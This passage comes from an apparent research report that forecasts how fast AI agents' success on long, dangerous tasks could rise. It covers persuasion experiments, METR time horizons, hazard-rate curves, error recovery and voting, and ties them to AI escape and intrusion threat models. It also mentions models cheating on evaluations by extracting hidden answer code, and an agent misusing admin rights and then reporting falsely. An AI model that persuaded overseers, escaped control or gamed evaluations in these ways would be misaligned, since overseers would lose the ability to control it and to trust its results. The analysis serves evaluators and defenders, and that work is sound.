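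Persuasion has been measured most directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and were competing for cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

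In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

The AI systems' advantage depended heavily on speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. Most of the effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. However, persuasion that lasted only a few minutes would still be enough to get someone to hand over a password.

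The 48% figure from these experiments is not an estimate of how often persuasion would succeed in an escape attempt. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about public policy or charity, with no reason to suspect a trick and little to lose by agreeing. An engineer guarding a system has reason to be suspicious and much more to lose. Toner also distinguishes building a relationship with one person by text, which she thinks AI can already do, from handling a video call full of people with conflicting aims. Still, the results make persuasion a less obvious bottleneck than it is in the worked examples, at least where the agent can do everything by text.

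No study found so far measures planning, situational awareness and persuasion in the same model on the same task. Separate studies measure planning in hours of work, situational awareness by how often a model spots a test, and persuasion in points on an opinion scale. Nobody has a way to convert these results into chances of success on one dangerous task, so it isn't possible to say which skill is the bottleneck or how far behind it is. A joint test would have to simulate whole attempts and record how often each skill succeeded when the earlier ones had succeeded, because a model that persuades volunteers half the time may do much better or worse when it needs somebody's help during a real plan.

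## Whether errors on long tasks compound at a constant rate

Raising success on a long task from 5% to 50% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 4.3. How many months that takes depends on how fast errors are falling and on whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, as the product rule assumes. Most of the evidence on this comes from METR's time horizons, and a smaller group of studies examines tasks step by step.

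### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete its tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there is no good human time. Each model usually attempts each task six or eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. In early 2026 there were about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long.

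METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In terms of odds, it is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the length of the task. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a log-logistic curve, which looks like a smooth S when task length is on a logarithmic axis. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

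A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns against the common reading that an agent can work alone for two hours, and explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The human time is for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an expert who already knows the code.

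### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, asked how an agent could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, since a 16-hour task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one 8-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it never changes, success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

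success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling t squares the success rate, because 2^(−2t/h) is 2^(−t/h) multiplied by itself. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks and 24% of four-hour tasks. These predictions are the same whether we treat an hour's work as one step or sixty.

The model also fixes how every other horizon relates to the 50% horizon. To find the length at which success is p, set 2^(−t/h) equal to p and take logarithms:

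t/h = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success this gives 0.32. (As a check, three stretches at 80% each give 0.8³, or 51%.) For 90% it gives about 1/7, and for 99% about 1/70. From there, each tenfold cut in the failure rate divides the horizon by about ten. The slope of METR's curve can differ from model to model, but Ord's curve has no other parameter to adjust once h is known, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon should be 0.32 for every agent.

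### Testing the ratio

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The first four rows come from METR's original suite and the last from a larger one. Ord used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and thought 0.25 was close enough to 0.32, given the noisy data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's numbers for o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most about 0.19. All of these ratios are below 0.32, and the one for Opus 4.5 is far below.

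A low ratio means that success drops early and then declines slowly, as it would if the hazard rate fell during a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard, which is the rate of failure among runs that haven't yet failed, stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for humans was about 0.37, so people's failure rate dropped steeply once they got through the start of a task. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear relation to model size.

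Ord accepted the result within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was still puzzled that the estimated k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those of other agents, because he had expected it to be closer to the human estimate. A k between 0.6 and 0.9 implies a ratio between 0.15 and 0.28, which covers o3, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4.5 would need a k of about 0.48 to match its ratio.

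The data don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic curve for seven. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling choices, ran a harder test. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The winner was a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model. The Weibull curve and the ordinary log-logistic did about equally well. (METR didn't enter a plain constant hazard in this contest.)

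If all models share one slope, they also share one ratio, which is about 0.19 based on METR's figures for Opus 4.6. The spread in the table, from 0.25 down to 0.09, would then be mostly noise, and newer models wouldn't be getting less reliable relative to their 50% horizons.

The very low ratios are questionable for other reasons too. A log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few, the fitted curve becomes too shallow. METR checked this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This raised the ratio from 0.10 to more than 0.22. Until March 2026, a separate mistake in METR's fitting made every curve slightly too shallow.

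Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's guess is less accurate. Some tasks listed as two hours really take 40 minutes and others take six hours, so success appears to fall more gradually with length than it does. A rough correction raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 0.10 to 0.17, though METR stresses how uncertain that correction is.

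A few results even suggest that the hazard rises. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none between two and four hours. With a constant hazard, it should have succeeded on about 36% of the longer tasks. The samples are small, though, and the model may have failed all the longer tasks because a handful of them needed something it lacked.

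Newer models haven't made the test easier. In its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. It detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An agent's hazard rate per hour therefore depends on the kind of work, whether or not that rate stays constant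 during a task.

### An average can rise gently while each task rises steeply

METR's curve is an average over many tasks. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that this could make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant on every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success is 45% on two-hour tasks. The squaring rule would give 20% on four-hour tasks, but the average is 36%, because almost all the remaining successes come from the easy tasks, which have a lower hazard.

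METR's results show that tasks of the same length vary this much. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, six attempts would have all given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The time tasks take people is a useful guide to their average difficulty, but it poorly predicts whether a model can do a particular one.

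The distinction matters to an overseer because a dangerous act is a single task, not an average over many. Suppose five tasks take a human the same time, but each is four times as hard for AI systems as the one before. Each task's hazard is constant during an attempt and halves every four months.

| Months | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
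| 8 | 71% | 25% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 16 | 92% | 71% | 25% | 0.4% | 0% | 38% |
| 24 | 98% | 92% | 71% | 25% | 0.4% | 57% |

The average rises by 14 to 19 percentage points every 8 months and takes about 21 months to go from 5% to 50%. Any single task goes from 5% to 50% in about 8 months. Someone who expected task D to improve as steadily as the average would see no progress for 16 months and then be caught off guard by how fast it rose.

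Individual tasks needn't follow a constant hazard either. The example shows only that METR's gentle curve is compatible with steep rises on individual tasks, so the evidence that convinced Ord to give up the constant hazard may instead reflect how varied the tasks are. He had already written in his footnote that the mechanism could hold for every task without being visible in the aggregate.

### From horizons to months

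To turn these curves into calendar time, we need to know how fast horizons grow. Ord's first paper used METR's early estimate that they double every seven months, but growth has since been faster. A METR author wrote in January 2026 that horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled every three and a half months. Newsroom America reports the trend as a doubling every four months.

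Under a constant hazard, an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task one half-life long and a 5% chance on a task 4.3 half-lives long. For success on a given task to rise from 5% to 50%, the agent's half-life must therefore grow 4.3 times, which is 2.1 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over 8 months. Longer tasks reach 5% later, but the rise from 5% to 50% again takes the same time for tasks of any length.

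Other curves give very different answers. On a log-logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by only 2^β, and the Opus 4.5 figures imply a β of about 0.58. Raising the odds from 1:19 (a 5% chance) to even then takes 7.3 doublings, or 29 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success 12 months before it reaches 50% | Months from 5% to 50% |
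|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard (Weibull, k = 1.5) | 0.47 | about 1 in 6 million | 6 |
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Falling hazard (Weibull, k = 0.6) | 0.15 | 9% | 14 |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all models | 0.19 | 15% | 20 |
| Log-logistic, Opus 4.5 figures | 0.09 | 23% | 29 |

(The k of 1.5 is only an illustration of a rising hazard. All five rows assume that the curve keeps its shape while the horizon grows.)

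The 29 months in the last row depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. If the log-logistic fit is right, Opus 4.5 should succeed 5% of the time on tasks that take a person 740 hours, but METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours. A Weibull curve through the same two horizons puts the 5% point at about 100 hours and gives a climb of 18 months. At the other end, the log-logistic fit implies that Opus 4.5 reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the choice of curve can change them by a factor of 20.

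OpenAI's records of its own research work provide a check from outside METR's task suite. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the success rate of the company's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% by the autumn. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

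Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so if the hazard were constant, their success rate would be the square of the shorter group's. That would be 5% in March and 21% in the autumn, well below the actual 13% and 35%. Success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's first model allows, as it does in METR's data.

The same numbers can test the speed of the rise. Assume that seven months passed between the two measurements and that horizons doubled every four months:

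| Tasks | March | Constant hazard predicts | Log-logistic with a common slope predicts | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 65% | 45% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 55% | 29% | 35% |

The gentler curve does much better, though some of that is probably luck. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which jobs they gave the agents as the models improved. Success also varied widely between jobs, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code to serve models to users. The overall success rate is another average over easy and hard tasks, so we should expect it to rise gently even if each kind of job improved steeply.

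The doubling time is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If horizons for some dangerous task double every eight months instead of every four, each figure in the months column doubles. With a constant hazard, the success rate would then take about 17 months to rise from 5% to 50%.

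Success rates rise slowly at the high end in any case. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months and the hazard is constant, its success rate on a given task takes about 11 months to rise from 50% to 90%, and two years to rise from 50% to 99%. An attacker who can try repeatedly can therefore use an agent earlier than a business that needs to rely on it.

### What happens to accuracy during a run

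METR's data compare whole tasks of different lengths. Researchers have to examine the steps within a run to learn whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works.

Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total task. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100.

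Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was perfectly correct, and it was lower still when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way makes more mistakes when the text so far is full of them. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

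However, self-conditioning affects end-to-end success only when an agent could otherwise repair an error and carry on. If any error is fatal, the run has already failed by the time the model can read its own mistake. The hazard rate on such a task depends on accuracy after an error-free history, and that accuracy declined because of length alone.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks, over 10,664 runs. Three tasks gave the model a stream of instructions, for example to track several account balances or edit a string of characters. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time, so it couldn't plan ahead. Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success as the number of steps grew. A geometric decline, which is the product rule, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.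 In the other eight, success stayed high and then fell sharply.

That seems to support a constant hazard, but Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. He takes this to mean that the hazard was rising, but it may not have been. Agents rarely recovered from an error, and a model with a wrong account balance will probably keep reporting wrong balances. Average accuracy would then fall during a run because more of the runs had already gone wrong, even if the chance of a first error stayed the same.

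The chain-following results are better evidence of a rising hazard:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Constant hazard predicts for 16, from the result at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

All three fell faster than the squaring rule predicts. The figures are noisy, though. Each seems to come from only about 15 runs, and one small model did better at 16 steps than at 4. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

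Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%. The projections would make sense if he projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results, because a few combinations with almost perfect steps would keep the average up at a hundred steps. If so, this is again the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks, and it is strong enough to make a set of steep curves look nearly flat when averaged.

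Mittal also tested whether the decline came from the number of steps or the length of the text. Performance declined faster when the model could see less of the history, with the number of steps unchanged. It declined at about the same rate whether the instructions came all in one message or one at a time. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues found some effect of length even with a clean history, but the two results are compatible if shortening the history also removes information the model needs.

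Longer tasks can also differ in kind from shorter ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 attempts in total. The tasks were split evenly across three fields (software engineering, web research and document processing) and across four ranges of the time a human would need. They report that reliability declines more than proportionally as tasks become more complex.

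Their results by type of work suggest that task length alone doesn't explain the decline. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A short software task might be fixing a bug in one function, and a long one might be moving a whole codebase to a new version of its language. The longer task probably has harder steps as well as more of them, so a steeper decline across tasks doesn't show that an agent gets worse as it works through a task.

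Khanal and colleagues found that some agents stopped making coherent progress during a run and started using their tools in no particular pattern, which the researchers call a meltdown. They detected meltdowns by looking for a sudden increase in how disordered the last five tool calls were. The strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, apparently because they tried more ambitious plans. After a meltdown, the hazard rate is presumably very high, however low it was before.

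Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came closer to changing length alone. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting extra steps or joining tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models and had a language model label the cause of each failure. On a sample of 40 runs, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

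As tasks grew longer, more of the failures came from bad planning and forgetting. An agent might lose track of a constraint given at the start, which can't happen on a one-step task. A robot agent that reliably moved a single block could fail completely on a task that required three steps in a row. Compounding can't explain that, since even a 90% success rate per step would give a 73% success rate over three steps. The longer task needed an ability that the shorter one did not, so a forecast based on the short task's error rate would have been far too high.

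### Rising and falling hazards, and how much warning each gives

METR's data suggest a hazard that falls with task length, and the step-by-step studies suggest one that is constant or rises. Both can be right, because an average over tasks of very different difficulty contains almost no information about how risk changes within a task. If the five tasks in the earlier example had rising hazards, with k at 1.5, the success rate on each would go from almost nothing to 14%, 78% and 97% at eight-month intervals. The average would go from 3% to 18%, 38% and 58%, nearly the same as in the earlier example.

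The studies also cover different systems. Most of the evidence for rising hazards comes from models that answer without reasoning first, or from small or old models, and Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed one of the causes. Agents capable of a serious attack in 2026 reason at length, which gives some grounds to expect flatter hazards from them, but the planning failures that Wang and colleagues found occurred in GPT-5 and Claude models. *The Horizon Gap* lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

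Early warning depends on how long rare successes precede common ones. Suppose that a year before models reach a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at it, as AISI did with The Last Ones. If success follows the log-logistic curve with a common slope, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 80%. With a Weibull k of 0.6, it is about 61%. Under a constant hazard, it is 4%, and doesn't become high (78%) until about six months before the 50% point. With a rising hazard, ten attempts would probably still produce no successes at six months.

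Because the danger lies in particular tasks, the 8 months implied by a constant hazard is a safer planning figure than the 20 or 29 months from METR's averages. Even 8 months assumes steady progress, and progress seems to have been faster on Zero Energy, the AISI simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in all 11 attempts. A model needs a true success rate of at least 76% to have even a 5% chance of 11 straight successes. If Sol's true rate was 20% or less, then on a constant hazard one release brought about two and a half doublings, which would take ten months at the usual pace. The setup error that gave Astra a head start may account for some of this difference.

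The shape of the hazard also affects how far failed attempts get. Take a task on which an agent succeeds 5% of the time. If the hazard falls during the task (k = 0.6), half of the failures happen in the first 8% of the task. With a constant hazard (k = 1), half happen in the first 22%, and with a rising hazard (k = 1.5), half happen in the first 36%. In an intrusion with 32 equal steps, these points fall around steps 3, 7 and 12. An agent that fails at step 3 has probably done nothing that looks like an attack. A rising hazard therefore gives evaluators the least warning from rare successes, but makes failed attempts easier to recognise.

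## What error recovery, checking and repeated attempts change

The product rule, pⁿ, treats the first error as the end of a run. But an agent can fix a mistake, other software can check its work before the mistake spreads, and some tasks allow unlimited attempts. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore call pⁿ "only a baseline" in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

### A model with repairs

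Their appendix contains a small model of how repairs affect a run, which is always clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q and becomes contaminated. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

The agent's recovery rate, the chance that it repairs an error before the error ruins the task, is therefore r/(r + b). The table uses the example values from Wang and colleagues, with q at 3% and b at 5%, over 100 steps.

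| Chance of repair per step (r) | Recovery rate | Runs that have not failed | Runs that end clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 77% | 73% |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. Repairing five errors in six has roughly the same effect as making a sixth as many. Raising success on a long task from 5% to 50% requires cutting fatal errors by a factor of 4.3. An agent that began to repair about 77% of its mistakes could achieve this without making fewer of them.

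Gains in accuracy and in recovery also multiply. If a new model makes half as many errors and recovers from 80% of them instead of 67%, its fatal errors fall by a factor of 3.3. Someone who measured only the error rate would expect a factor of 2.

The model leaves out one awkward fact, which is that errors tend to lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. (Harder problems may account for part of that drop.)

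### How often agents repair their own errors

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

To see how common this is, they studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and traced the failure back to its earliest cause. Errors typically entered early, about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier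 noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, they would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

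The study covers only failed runs, so these figures can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. If an agent had repaired the error, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. In several runs, the agents repaired one error but then failed because of a different one. A language model also did the annotation, and no human has yet checked a subset of it.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured recovery more directly in *CUA-Recovery*. They let agents work on long office tasks spanning several desktop applications, found the step where each failed run first went wrong, and restarted the agent 0 to 25 steps after that point. The agent saw its own history but was not told that it contained an error. They counted a success if the agent completed the task in at least one of three tries.

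| Agent | Success on shorter tasks from a clean start | How often it noticed its own error | Success after its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85% | 16–32% | 19–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 19–44% | 0–8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 67% | 8–19% | 7–23% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5% | 14–26% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover the different restart points. The last column partly reflects harder tasks, since each agent resumed only runs that it had already failed. But noticing errors is a different skill from doing the task. OpenCUA-72B did very poorly on the tasks, yet it noticed its mistakes more often than Kimi-K3 did. Across all six agents tested, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't, so agents usually failed even when they noticed the error.

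Agents detect tool errors more reliably when they receive an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models, in which the researchers made the agents' tools fail on purpose. The detection rate was 91.3% when a tool returned an error message and 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Agents also reported problems about 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates their ability to recognize wrong values. Errors that produce no message matter more on long tasks. In the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the median error took 17 steps to become visible.

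### Voting on every step

An outside check doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistakes. The simplest is a vote, in which several copies of a model do each step separately and the system takes the majority answer. Suppose each copy gets 10% of steps wrong, the copies err independently, and the task has 100 steps.

| Votes per step | Errors per step after the vote | Success on the whole task |
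|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 76% |

The model is the same in every row. Seven times as much computation makes success more than 28,000 times as likely.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts if it carries each signal on many lines at once and keeps restoring the majority value, provided that each part fails rarely enough. His result holds even when the parts that take the majority can fail too.

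The gain from voting depends on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose the 10% error rate includes 1% of steps on which every copy gives the same wrong answer. Seven votes then give a success rate of 30% instead of 76%, and no number of votes can raise it above 37%. If the model is wrong more than half the time on some step, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. They may also rely on the same bad information. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the systems used a source of evidence they shared. Sinha and colleagues found that pooling parallel answers on their running-total task improved results less than using a larger model did.

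### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective on the right kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The best models of the time rarely got past five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

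Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The copy received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins by a margin of k votes with probability

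1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where p is the chance that one vote is right. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps would on its own have an even chance of a mistake within about 700 moves. With k = 3, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion. The system made every move correctly.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt included the strategy, so no copy had to work out a plan. Each move depends only on the current positions, so a copy doesn't need a long history, which could cause mistakes. Answers can be compared exactly, so votes are easy to count. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step. The vote didn't use these answers, but the researchers could use them to measure the error rate beforehand and choose k.

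Even here the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, because such answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong.

An attack on a company's network has few of these features. Its steps differ, the attacker has to find the route, and two good commands may look nothing alike. A vote can choose a command before the agent runs it, but can't undo an alarm the command has set off. Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks that need insight as well as execution to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a more general theory, in which sound local checks keep errors near zero even on very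 deep tasks. The theory excludes debates between agents because agents can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Many tries

Voting is a way to get one run right. An attacker may not care how many runs go wrong, as long as one succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. As a rule of thumb, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/s attempts, where s is the success rate per attempt, so an agent that succeeds one time in 1,000 needs about 3,000.

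Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 30% success rate has a pass@10 of 97% and a pass^10 of 0.0006%. A high pass@k is enough for a burglar, who needs to succeed only once, but a business that relies on the agent every day needs it to succeed almost every time.

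Repeated attempts also make the danger arrive earlier. On a task of 100 equal steps, a single attempt has an even chance of success once the model errs on 0.7% of steps. Someone who can make 300 attempts has an even chance of at least one success when the model errs on 5.9% of steps. If errors halve every four months, that is about a year earlier. The chance of success also rises faster with 300 attempts, going from 5% to 50% in about two months, compared with eight months for a single attempt. Defenders who look only for successful attacks would therefore have very little time to respond.

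The attempts have to be independent here too. If a model lacks something that a particular target requires, it will fail every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. Trying many different targets avoids this problem better than trying one target many times.

Repeated attempts matter most for harms that need only one success across many targets, such as breaking into any one of a thousand companies or getting a password out of any one employee. They matter much less for acts that allow only one try, such as an escape attempt that gets the system shut down if it fails.

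One-try acts also leave less room for repairs. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a watchful opponent raises b, the chance that an unrepaired error becomes fatal at the next step. With r at 0.25, raising b from 5% to 50% cuts the chance of surviving 100 steps from 64% to 14%. Some errors can't be repaired at all. A developer can reset a test database but can't unsend a message, and an engineer who has become suspicious will probably stay suspicious. Retrying can also cause damage. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated an already completed action in 53% of trials.

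### Whether recovery is a better source of jumps than combined skills

In theory, voting can make success rise more suddenly than combining skills can. Adding skills to a task can at most halve the interval over which success climbs from 5% to 50%, while voting can shrink it further, limited only by how independent the errors in different votes are. Requiring the winning answer to lead by k votes multiplies the log-odds of success on each step by k, so on a long task the interval falls from 1.46 logits to 1.46/k. With k = 3, the error rate has to fall by a factor of only 1.6, instead of 4.3, for success to climb from 5% to 50%. On the 20-disk puzzle, the model's own error rate would have to fall from 1.4% to 0.9%, which would take less than three months if it halved every four months.

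Error recovery produces a sudden jump in ability if the recovery rate itself rises quickly. At a fixed rate, it only scales down the number of fatal errors. There is some reason to think the rate could rise quickly, because agents may already have an ability to recover that they don't use. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that agents had completed, pushed the agents off course partway through, and tested whether they could get back. They counted a recovery as successful if replaying the rest of the original actions still finished the task and the screen matched. Agents left to continue as usual seldom recovered. When the researchers added a separate recovery procedure and showed it the earlier state to restore, the success rate rose more than tenfold.

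That gain did not require a better model. *The Horizon Gap* likewise reports that the software around a model, including its rules for retrying and recovering, often limits the length of task it can finish. Someone who wrote better software for an existing model could therefore get a sudden improvement that no test of the model alone had shown. But the researchers told the recovery procedure which state to go back to, and an agent on a real task would not have that help. Poor recovery also made things worse in some runs.

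Finding an error is a separate task from correcting it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they rarely catch and reverse a single early mistake, and reports that a small, cheap model can learn to find that mistake. General-purpose models are still bad at this. Wang and colleagues report that the best of six leading models used as judges in that study found the first mistake in under a third of runs.

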